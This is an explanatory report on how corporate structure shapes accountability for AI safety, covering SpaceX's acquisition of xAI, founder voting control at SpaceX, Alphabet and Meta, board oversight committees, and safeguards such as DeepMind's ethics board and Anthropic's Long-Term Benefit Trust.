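# AI developers inside larger companies: corporate structure and accountability for safety

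## How AI developers come to sit inside larger companies

Many developers of the most capable AI models are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta trains its models in-house, and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has belonged to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but much larger technology firms own shares in both. These arrangements bear on who inside a large corporation is accountable when an AI model causes harm.

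Safety accountability exists where identifiable people, such as the executive who approved a model's release, must explain their safety decisions to someone who can check those decisions and impose a consequence. A regulator, court or board committee can check them only if it can see the test results themselves and not just the developer's summary. The consequence of a bad answer might be a dismissal, a fine or a lost lawsuit. A company can be careful without any of this because its founder happens to care about safety, but outsiders then depend on the founder continuing to care and have no remedy if that changes.

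Even identifying who is accountable can be hard. In early 2026 the social network X was under investigation in Europe over accusations that Grok had spread sexualised deepfake images of real women and children, as Reuters reported in *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But xAI had built the model and owned X, and by the first week of February SpaceX owned xAI. A complaint could plausibly go to any of the three companies, or to Elon Musk, who controlled them all.

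### What stays separate

Under company law, a developer can sit inside or beside a larger firm in several ways. These differ in whether the developer keeps its own board, accounts, contracts, and liability for the harm it causes.

A division is a part of a company with no legal existence of its own. It has a head and a budget but no directors. It cannot sign a contract or own a patent, so the company does both, and anyone the division harms has to sue the company. Investors see its results only if the company reports it as a segment, with its own figures in the accounts. This arrangement is the most convenient for an injured person, because all of the company's assets are available to pay the claim. It is less suited to checking decisions beforehand, because no board oversees only the AI developer, and the head of the division is an employee whom the chief executive can overrule or move.

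A wholly owned subsidiary is a separate legal company whose shares all belong to the parent. It has directors, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts, and courts normally hold it alone liable for what it does. The parent can be liable in a few narrow cases, which are when it guaranteed a debt, when its own staff made the harmful decision, or when a court disregards the separation between the companies because the parent abused it, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

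The subsidiary's board is a weaker check on the parent than it looks. The parent appoints and can remove the directors, who are often its own executives. Delaware's courts, the most influential in American company law, expect the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to run it in the parent's interest. The parent also usually reports the subsidiary's finances only as part of its consolidated accounts. It can therefore make the decisions while leaving the liability with the subsidiary, although accountability for safety broadly requires whoever makes the decisions to be liable for them.

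Where the larger company holds only a minority stake, the developer keeps its own board, accounts, contracts and liabilities. The investor gets a shareholder's votes plus whatever it has negotiated, which might be a board seat, a veto over a sale, or a contract to supply the developer with computing power. A supply contract can matter more than the votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). With commitments that large, Anthropic has to stay on good terms with its suppliers, some of which are also shareholders. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic stock worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, or more than 7 or 9 per cent of the company, depending on how one counts the shares.

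An independent listed company has no parent. Its directors answer to its own shareholders, it publishes audited accounts, and any risk disclosures it must make concern its own business rather than a small part of a conglomerate's. It can still have a controlling owner. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 as a controlled company, meaning that one holder or group has over half the votes for directors or otherwise commands the vote; its seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent. It is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

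### The main developers in late 2026

| Developer | Form | Owner or main holders | Is the top company listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Division of Google, with a British subsidiary inside it | Alphabet, through Google | Yes |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division | Meta Platforms | Yes |
| Microsoft AI | Division | Microsoft | Yes |
| Amazon (Nova models) | Division | Amazon | Yes |
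| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Subsidiary as of June 2026, increasingly run as a division | SpaceX | Yes, since 12 June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Separate public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft (minority stake), other investors and staff | No |
| Anthropic | Independent public benefit corporation | Co-founders (voting control), Amazon and Google (minority stakes), public shareholders | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
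| Qwen | Team inside Alibaba | Alibaba Group | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Separate private company beside the hedge fund High-Flyer | Liang Wenfeng, who also co-founded the fund | No |

The division is the most common form here, and it leaves the developer least separate from its parent company. Most of these divisions were built inside their parents, but Google DeepMind was formed in 2023, when Google combined DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research group it had built itself.

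A few corporations also own all or part of more than one AI developer. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic, which compete with each other. Microsoft has its own model-building division and a large stake in OpenAI. A developer described as independent may therefore be partly owned by a company that competes with it.

DeepSeek is unusual because no parent company connects it to the hedge fund that paid for its early work. They are connected through Liang, who founded DeepSeek and co-founded the fund, so they are better described as sister companies than as parent and subsidiary. xAI had much the same relationship with SpaceX until February 2026.

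### How SpaceX absorbed xAI

Musk launched xAI in 2023, promising a "truth-seeking" AI that could rival OpenAI's, as Republic World recounts in *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*. The startup put Grok inside X, formerly Twitter, which Musk also owned.

On 28 March 2025 the AI developer xAI bought X's holding company, and so came to own the social network that distributed its chatbot and supplied it with data. According to Reuters, xAI also took on $12 billion of X's debt. It then borrowed at least another $5 billion.

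SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, paying entirely in its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined group at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Both companies were private and controlled by Elon Musk. TaxProf Blog noted in *What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) that the deal went ahead without consulting all the investors and without a fairness opinion, the customary letter from an investment bank on whether a price is fair. Investors who were not consulted had no chance to ask about the price or the future of xAI's safety work.

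SpaceX acquired xAI through a triangular merger, people familiar with the deal told Reuters. The buyer in a triangular merger sets up a shell company, which merges with the target, and the target's shareholders receive shares in the buyer. The result is a separate subsidiary that keeps the target's contracts and debts. SpaceX used two intermediary companies in Nevada. The structure let xAI's shareholders defer tax and avoided triggering clauses in xAI's debt agreements that could have forced early repayment.

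Keeping xAI as a subsidiary also kept its liabilities in xAI. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, told Reuters that when a target becomes a subsidiary, its past liabilities do not necessarily pass to the buyer, and that this is a key reason to structure a purchase this way. At the time, those liabilities included any that might result from the European investigation into Grok's images. Because SpaceX owns all of xAI, a large fine on xAI would still make SpaceX poorer by the same amount, up to the value of its stake. But the structure limits claimants' ability to reach SpaceX's other assets, such as its rockets and satellites.

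In March, TaxProf Blog warned that all information on the deal's structure was still indirect or speculative. Better evidence came when SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public and had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company to potential investors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, confirms the dates of both mergers and treats xAI as a distinct company within the group.

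Musk had already announced in May that "xAI will be dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would become SpaceX's AI products under the name SpaceXAI. He was replying on X to a post about a deal that gave Anthropic the use of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis.

The June filing indicates that xAI had not been dissolved by the time SpaceX was about to list. It defines "xAI" as X.AI Holdings LLC or, before the February merger, X.AI Holdings Corp. The holding company had therefore changed from a corporation to a limited liability company with the acquisition, but it still existed as a separate company on 1 June, some weeks after Musk's post. It is unclear whether SpaceX has dissolved it since then. Moon, in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), reported in early July that the xAI account on X had announced the rebranding, but a company can change its brand and remain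 the same legal entity.

While the LLC exists, it can hold contracts, owe money and be sued, and SpaceX can argue that it isn't liable for claims against xAI. If SpaceX dissolved the LLC and took over the business, SpaceX itself would make the models, sign the contracts and be the defendant in lawsuits. Musk's announcement suggests that xAI will be run as a division of SpaceX while remaining a separate legal entity, whereas Reuters described it in February as a subsidiary able to run its operations independently. SpaceX may well control Grok centrally while the LLC limits its liability, though only SpaceX's internal papers could show how decisions about the models are made.

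SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June, with Musk in control of the vote. The listing gave outsiders more information about the AI business than lawyers had expected. In February, securities lawyers told Reuters that xAI might fall below the 20 per cent threshold at which American rules treat an acquired business as significant, in which case SpaceX would generally not have had to include xAI's financial statements in its filings. But SpaceX restated its consolidated accounts for all the periods shown to include the past results of xAI and X, because Musk's control of both sides made these transactions "between entities under common control".

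SpaceX also reports an AI segment, which is some help, but the segment's figures combine Grok with the data-centre business and the whole of the social network X. In the second quarter of 2026, the former xAI brought in $2.56 billion of revenue, up from $737 million a year earlier, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Nobody can work out from such a total how much SpaceX spends on testing Grok for dangerous behaviour.

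### The talks with Tesla

SpaceXAI may soon become part of an even larger company. In October 2026 Musk disclosed that SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla had each formed a special committee of directors to consider a merger. He argued that a merger would let the two companies work more closely on chip design, robotics and software, as Rao and Hoffman reported in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (2026). Negotiations advanced through November. On 3 December Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board and leads its committee, told the annual shareholder meeting that the two sides had made progress but had not reached agreement and might not, according to The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting*.

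The procedure for a merger of Tesla and SpaceX is much more formal than the one in February. More than half of Tesla's outstanding shares would have to back a deal, according to CNA's *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger*. Musk says he has recused himself from the discussions, but SpaceX has said that a deal would need his approval. The committees consist of directors who do not have financial interests in both companies or close relationships with anyone who does. Their main task, according to Hindustan Times's *SpaceX and Tesla Close In on Merger to Consolidate Musk's Empire*, is to set the number of SpaceX shares that each Tesla share would fetch, on terms that protect the directors from accusations of favouring Musk. Regulators in the European Union and China would probably examine the deal too, the Chinese partly because SpaceX is an American military contractor. These reports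 cover checks on price, conflicts of interest and national security, but not who would be accountable for the safety of Grok in a company worth about $3.5 trillion that also makes cars, robots and rockets.

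## Who controls the parent company

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors normally appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Whoever controls the shareholder vote at a parent company can therefore decide who runs the AI developer inside it. Founders control that vote at SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, although they own less than half of each company.

### How votes differ from ownership

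In the simplest arrangement, every share has one vote, so someone with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes. A company with dual-class shares sells shares with one vote each to the public and leaves its founders with shares that carry more, usually ten. If a founder holds 100 of a company's 1,000 shares, and his carry ten votes each, he has 1,000 votes and everyone else together has 900. He owns 10 per cent of the company but has 52.6 per cent of the votes, enough to win any majority vote.

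If a founder's ten-vote shares make up a fraction b of all shares, and the rest carry one vote each, his fraction of the votes is 10b / (10b + 1 − b). He has a majority when b is more than 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. With 20 per cent of the shares, he has 71.4 per cent of the votes.

A company can further reduce the stake needed for control by issuing shares with no votes, as Alphabet has done. Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, are only 6.9 per cent of its shares but give their holders 58.9 per cent of the votes. If its non-voting Class C shares had one vote each, Class B holders would have about 43 per cent.

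The gap between votes and ownership matters for safety because the person who decides to take a risk bears only part of the loss if it goes wrong. If a reckless release costs the company $1 billion in fines, a founder with 10 per cent of the shares bears $100 million of the loss. The other shareholders bear the remaining $900 million, even though they could not have outvoted him.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

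SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026 by selling Class A shares at $135 each, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). Class A shares have one vote each, while Class B shares have ten, and Musk holds 91.6 per cent of the Class B shares.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 82.4 per cent, or 82.3 per cent if the underwriting banks used their option to buy extra shares. The final prospectus repeats both figures, according to the orthogonal.info blog post *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). SpaceX later announced that the banks had used the option in full, so 82.3 per cent is the better number. The ownership table in the June filing shows 84.4 per cent because it also counts shares that Musk could buy with stock options.

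The same filing implies that Musk owns about 46 per cent of the shares. That includes about 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which he can already vote but will keep only if he meets certain conditions. Without them he would still have about 78 per cent of the votes. Musk would bear nearly half of any fall in SpaceX's value, much more than the founders of Alphabet or Meta would bear at their companies. The gap between votes and ownership is therefore not the main problem at SpaceX, and the terms attached to his shares are more unusual.

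Under SpaceX's charter, Class B holders voting on their own elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B share exists. That was five of the eight seats when the company listed. All shareholders vote on the remaining seats. Musk has most of the votes in both cases, so he can choose the entire board.

The separate election would let Musk keep electing most of SpaceX's board even if he sold most of his shares and owned only a small fraction of the company. A Class B share generally becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it, so Musk's sales would shrink the class along with his own holding. Other people hold only about 477 million Class B shares. Once his 366-day ban on selling ends, Musk could sell every share he is free to sell and still outvote them with his restricted shares alone.

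SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive, although boards normally have that power. Only holders of a majority of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so he would have to vote for his own removal. He can pass Class B shares to family members and certain trusts without the shares losing their ten votes each, so the arrangement could outlast him.

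Before SpaceX listed, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other asset owners, asked it to give every share one vote (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Failing that, the council wanted a sunset clause to end the extra votes within a reasonably limited period. It generally favours seven years, unless each class of shareholders votes to extend. The council conceded that founder-led companies can create substantial value, but said its concern was accountability to the people who provide the capital. It also objected to SpaceX's limits on lawsuits and shareholder proposals. SpaceX listed three days later with both classes of share.

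### Who sits on SpaceX's board

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and to leave pay and the choice of board candidates to them. A controlled company can opt out of these rules, but it must still have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors.

SpaceX uses less of this freedom than it could. It counted five of its eight directors at the listing as independent, and it added a sixth independent director days later. It relies on the exemption for its compensation and nominating committee, because one of the three members, Antonio Gracias, is not on its list of independent directors. But it has reserved the right to use the other exemptions later, so the independent majority depends on whether Musk remains willing to have one.

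| Director | Other roles and ties | Independent, by SpaceX's count? | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer | No | None |
| Gwynne Shotwell | SpaceX's president and chief operating officer | No | None |
| Antonio Gracias | Runs the investment firm Valor; Tesla director, 2007–2021 | No | Compensation and nominating |
| Luke Nosek | Co-founder of PayPal; former DeepMind director | Yes | Compensation and nominating |
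| Ira Ehrenpreis | Current Tesla director | Yes | Compensation and nominating (chair) |
| Donald Harrison | Senior executive at Google | Yes | None |
| Randy Glein | Venture capitalist; observer on SpaceX's board from 2009 | Yes | Audit (chair) |
| Steve Jurvetson | Venture capitalist; Tesla director, 2009–2020 | Yes | Audit |
| Roelof Botha | Investor at Sequoia Capital | Yes | Audit |

Under stock exchange rules, a director's independence depends mostly on employment, payments and family ties. A director can pass the test after decades of doing business with the chief executive. SpaceX reviewed Ehrenpreis's Tesla ties before concluding that he met the standard, according to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026) noted that Botha was chief financial officer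 of PayPal when Musk was its chief executive. The Next Web's *Sequoia’s Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO* describes independence on this board as "a narrow, legal sort".

SpaceX doesn't pay its outside directors, which arguably makes it easier for them to object because they have no fee to lose. But some have far more at stake through their investments. Funds run by one of them, Gracias, hold about 503 million SpaceX shares, worth $68 billion at the offer price. An investor in that position has good reason to stop Musk from destroying the company, but less reason to delay a profitable model because of a danger that would fall mainly on the public.

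### Which directors watch AI safety

SpaceX planned only two board committees when it listed, and gave neither the job of overseeing AI safety. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the auditors and legal compliance. It might hear that Grok had broken an AI law, but its stated duties don't include judging whether a lawful release is wise. The compensation and nominating committee handles pay and board candidates.

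The full board oversees other major risks, and management is directly responsible for assessing and controlling them. Musk leads management and chairs the board. The directors include experienced investors and engineers, but their biographies in the June filing list no work on AI safety. The closest experience is Nosek's seat on DeepMind's board before Google bought the company.

Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were among the executives who signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is supposed to designate an independent board committee to oversee its AI controls. The committee would receive reports from the company's safety team and an outside auditor,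 and would have to make sure that the company fixed any problems they found, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The Jerusalem Post reported that the White House later met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). It is unclear whether SpaceX has named its board committee.

Such a committee would be an improvement at SpaceX because some directors would see evidence about Grok that had not passed through Musk first. They would be much better able to ask why a model was ready for release. But they would still owe their seats to Musk's votes, and he could replace them if they pressed too hard. The accord therefore provides for someone to check a safety decision, but it does not ensure that anyone can impose consequences on the person who made it.

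### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also control their company, with 52.7 per cent of the votes between them. Both sit on the board, but neither runs the company. Pichai is chief executive, and John Hennessy, an independent director, is chairman. Seven of the ten people nominated to the board in 2026 were independent, as were all members of the audit, risk, compensation and nominating committees, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

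In October 2025 Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to help it oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The Audit Committee continued to oversee financial and infrastructure risks, including whether Google's systems stay running. Alphabet says the full board oversees its approach to responsible AI development. The new committee would presumably be the first to deal with a dangerous Gemini model, since such a model could create all four kinds of risk the committee covers.

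Some shareholders wanted Alphabet to assign AI oversight more explicitly. *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, published by the investor network PRI, describes a proposal to add oversight of responsible AI development to the Audit Committee's charter. The committee would have reviewed how Alphabet carried out its own AI policies and discussed significant matters with the full board.

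Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals at the June 2026 meeting, and all failed. The most popular, a proposal for equal voting rights, got 31.1 per cent of the vote. If every Class B vote went against it and turnout was similar across the classes, about three-quarters of the other votes were in favour.

Meta's control structure is closer to SpaceX's. Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive, and holds about 13 per cent of the shares but about 60 per cent of the votes. He can propose a release as head of the company, and he has enough votes to elect the directors who review it.

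Microsoft and Amazon give shareholders one vote per share, and no shareholder in either company is near a majority. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and chairs its board, holds a small minority of its shares. The directors of either company could dismiss the chief executive over a safety failure, and shareholders could replace directors who refused to act. Replacing directors would require many separate investors to agree, which they rarely do except on financial matters.

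Microsoft has assigned responsible AI to its board's Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee. It is less clear which committee has that job at Meta or Amazon. Meta has promised to designate one under the White House accord, which six companies signed. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them.

### Can a controlling founder protect safety work?

Founder control lets a company move fast and plan for the long term, as Webull notes of SpaceX. Applied to AI, the argument is that a founder with most of the votes can ignore outside shareholders' dislike of the cost of safety testing and the release delays it causes. A safety team would then be more secure under such a founder than under a chief executive who has to worry about the next quarter's results.

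The claim about cost is plausible, since a developer that delays a model for further tests also delays the revenue from it. It is less obvious that shareholders would use their votes to cut safety work. Some Alphabet shareholders proposed more oversight of AI, and the board opposed their proposals. These shareholders may not represent the rest, but their proposals are the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

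Shareholders who think a company is too cautious can also sell their shares, and a founder's voting control doesn't stop the share price from falling. Musk has his own reasons to care about that price. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him a billion restricted shares, which vest in stages only if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Neither condition rewards him for making Grok safer. He may want to do that anyway, but his voting control doesn't free him from the financial pressure attributed to other shareholders in the argument.

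The argument depends most on what the founder wants, because the votes that let him protect a safety budget from shareholders also let him cut it against their wishes. For the argument to hold, he must value safety more than they do, even when a competitor is ahead and the tests are expensive. His successors must too, because SpaceX's ten-vote shares can pass to his family.

Critics of founder control argue that it leaves no one able to refuse the founder. This is a serious loss only if the founder sometimes wants to take a risk he shouldn't, someone else in the company can recognise it, and the board would be willing to act on that person's warning if the company had no controlling shareholder.

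The founder will almost certainly be wrong sometimes, however much he cares about safety. It is much less clear that an ordinary board would stop him. Directors work part-time and depend on management for most of their information. Those at Microsoft and Amazon also answer to shareholders who mainly want good returns, so they might well approve the same risky release. Their advantage is that they can change their minds after a warning and replace the chief executive.

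Regulators can fine SpaceX, courts can rule against it, customers can leave, and engineers can refuse to work on a model. But they mostly act after a release or without seeing the test results. A director who could see the results and dismiss Musk could act earlier, but SpaceX has no such director.

The case for founder control therefore depends on the founder being unusually safety-minded, while the case against it assumes only that the founder can make mistakes and that a board would sometimes do better. The case against seems stronger where the founder is also chief executive, as at SpaceX and Meta, because he would have to restrain himself. At Alphabet, Page and Brin could in principle use their votes to make Pichai delay a model, as defenders of founder control hope.

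### Musk's other companies

The argument for founder control also depends on the founder wanting what is best for that particular company. Musk has several companies, and their interests can differ. SpaceX's charter allows him and his affiliates to compete with SpaceX, and it waives the company's claim to certain business opportunities that come to him or to some of its directors. The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to reconsider the scope of that waiver.

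The conflict is most immediate with Tesla, where Musk is chief executive and Ehrenpreis is also a director. SpaceX and Tesla are working together on Macrohard, an AI software project, and Terafab, a chip-making project. Both projects are at an early stage, and the companies have not yet agreed on the financial terms or who will own the intellectual property. Better terms for one company may cost the other money, and Musk has a large stake in both.

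Joint projects also create a safety problem. If SpaceX trains a model and Tesla builds it into a product, each board may assume the other company has tested the combination. Musk could also place the riskier work in whichever company has weaker controls. There is no public evidence that he has done this, but a director of only one company would struggle to notice if he did.

Harrison's position is also awkward, because he is an executive at Google, whose models compete with Grok. SpaceX considered its business with Google and counts him as independent because the payments in each of the past three years did not exceed the greater of $200,000 or 5 per cent of revenue. That test limits his financial dependence on SpaceX, but it would still not be sensible to show a competitor's executive the detailed results of Grok's safety tests. He may therefore have to leave the room when the board discusses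 them, even though he is one of the few directors with a senior job at an AI company.

The council's usual remedy is for directors with a conflict to disclose it and let the others decide. The special committees in the Tesla merger talks are a version of this, although Musk keeps a veto because Class B holders vote separately on certain mergers. Boards usually form such committees for large transactions, where shareholders can sue over the price. They are much less likely to form one to decide how long SpaceX should test a new version of Grok before Tesla puts it in its cars.

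## Arrangements meant to keep safety decisions away from the owner

Some AI developers have tried to give safety decisions to people the owner cannot simply replace. They have used contractual promises, committees that must approve a release, and special classes of shares that elect directors. Each arrangement is meant to ensure that someone can refuse the person in charge, which SpaceX's board cannot do.

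The protection depends on who appoints these people, what they can block, what they are told, and who can abolish the arrangement. A committee with a veto over releases is no use if nobody tells it about a release, and not much use if the chief executive can dissolve it as soon as it blocks one.

### DeepMind's attempts at independence from Google

DeepMind's founders negotiated safety terms before Google bought the company in January 2014. Google agreed to create an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never published a list of the board's members.

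Accounts of what followed differ. Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, that the companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, that DeepMind might build. One of Hodson's sources said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a safety council that included Musk and met only once, at SpaceX. According to Musk's chief of staff at the time, Musk left the meeting believing that Google had no intention of letting the council limit its AI.

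These may have been two different bodies. The agreement Hodson described was much stronger because it was a contract, but it covered only AGI. Someone would first have had to declare that DeepMind had built AGI, and until then the board had no evident power to delay an ordinary product.

DeepMind's founders also wanted a new legal structure for the whole company, arguing that no single corporation should control a technology as powerful as AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder who later moved to Microsoft, recounts in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that they proposed a "global interest company", with independent trustees as well as the directors who ran the business. The negotiations took years. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google had ended them, and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told staff in April. Google instead gave ethical oversight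 of DeepMind's work to a council made up mostly of its own senior executives. Olson's 2024 book *Supremacy* gives a longer account.

DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. Google owned the company, supplied its computers and covered its losses. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that the group waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could threaten to resign, but they could not take the models with them. Google would have been paying for research that independent trustees could stop it from using. The founders would have had a better chance of securing a durable arrangement before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell.

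A smaller experiment at DeepMind ended in a similar way. In 2016 the company appointed a panel of outside reviewers for its health business, gave them access and a budget, and let them publish annual reports. The panel was better than the ethics board in one respect, because the public could read its findings. But it had no right to continue, and it ended when Google took over the health business in 2018.

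The 2023 merger with Google Brain made DeepMind even less separate from Google. Google DeepMind has since described two internal review bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its head of responsibility, Helen King, reviews research and products against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from more powerful future systems. The councils' leaders know the technology well and presumably see far more than an outside board would. But they are employees, and Google can change the councils' powers or membership at any time.

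The promise about military use also depended on Google. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed that commitment. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. He may sincerely have changed his mind about working with governments, but the promise did not bind either side if it lasted only until both changed their minds.

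### Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with representatives of both companies, to review new models before release. The board looked more promising than DeepMind's ethics board because it dealt with actual products and Microsoft could not fill it entirely with its own people.

In the best-known case involving the joint board, Microsoft apparently tested a product without the board's review. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test.

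Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It said a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved its first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. After the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that it had run a small test in which some results came from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

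These accounts now agree on the main point, that an unreleased model reached users without the review. They do not establish whether anyone at Microsoft chose to avoid the board or thought the test too small to need review. Either way, Microsoft had a copy of the model and its own search engine to put it in, so it could go ahead without the board's cooperation.

OpenAI's directors also heard about the test late. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a director learned of it from an employee in a corridor after a long board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Unlike the joint safety board, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, but it had to rely on him for information.

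The current status of the joint Deployment Safety Board is unclear. When Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, their published summary covered Microsoft's stake, its rights to OpenAI's technology and an expert panel to verify any claim that OpenAI had built AGI, but did not mention the board. The board may still meet under some other agreement, but outsiders cannot rely on it.

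### xAI's years as a benefit corporation

Musk made a different kind of public commitment when he incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Lora Kolodny reported for CNBC in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024, according to Nevada state records. The company did not announce the change, and it did not resume the status when it merged with X in March 2025.

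At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for what he saw as abandoning its charitable mission. His case could be right even if xAI had behaved no better. The episode is still a good test of how much benefit-corporation status matters when one person controls the company.

xAI's benefit corporation status probably protected very little. It required directors to consider the public as well as shareholders, and under Nevada law, benefit corporations must also report each year on the benefit they have pursued. But it did not create a separate body to review Grok or give anyone outside the company a right to see its test results. Shareholders still elected the directors and could vote to end the status. Dropping it mainly removed a legal reason a director could have given for putting safety ahead of profit.

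The February 2026 merger with SpaceX did not restore a public benefit purpose, because SpaceX is an ordinary business corporation. The people running Grok now answer to directors who have no such purpose to balance against profit.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has no parent company, so its safeguards are meant to restrain its own founders and investors. It described them to prospective shareholders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic has five classes of shares.

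| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on most shareholder matters | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes "Class T" directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
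| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' 50.1 per cent does not shrink when Anthropic issues more shares, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts at every vote. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to use the share, though some decisions need more. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A voters, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of at least three other founders to win a contested vote, whereas Musk can win one alone. One of the other founders is Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

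The main exception to the founders' control is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It is meant to keep the company to its mission of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees choose their own successors. This makes them unusually hard for a chief executive to replace. Their chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health.

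The trust controls three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board outright. It also nominates a fourth director, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Anthropic expects the founders to control that committee, according to the Associated Press report in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The Tech Portal counts the fourth seat as the trust's, which would give the trust a majority. Founder LLC and the other voting shareholders elect the remaining three directors, so the founders decide those elections.

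Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which limits the trust. Nasdaq allows her to serve on it only because Anthropic is a controlled company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic has that status because the trust has so much power over the board.

If the trustees decided that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not block the release themselves. When the trust was new, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trustees could not dismiss Dario Amodei either. They could urge the three directors they control to act and, if that failed, replace them. They would still need one more vote, most likely from a director the founders had accepted. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree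 with management may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

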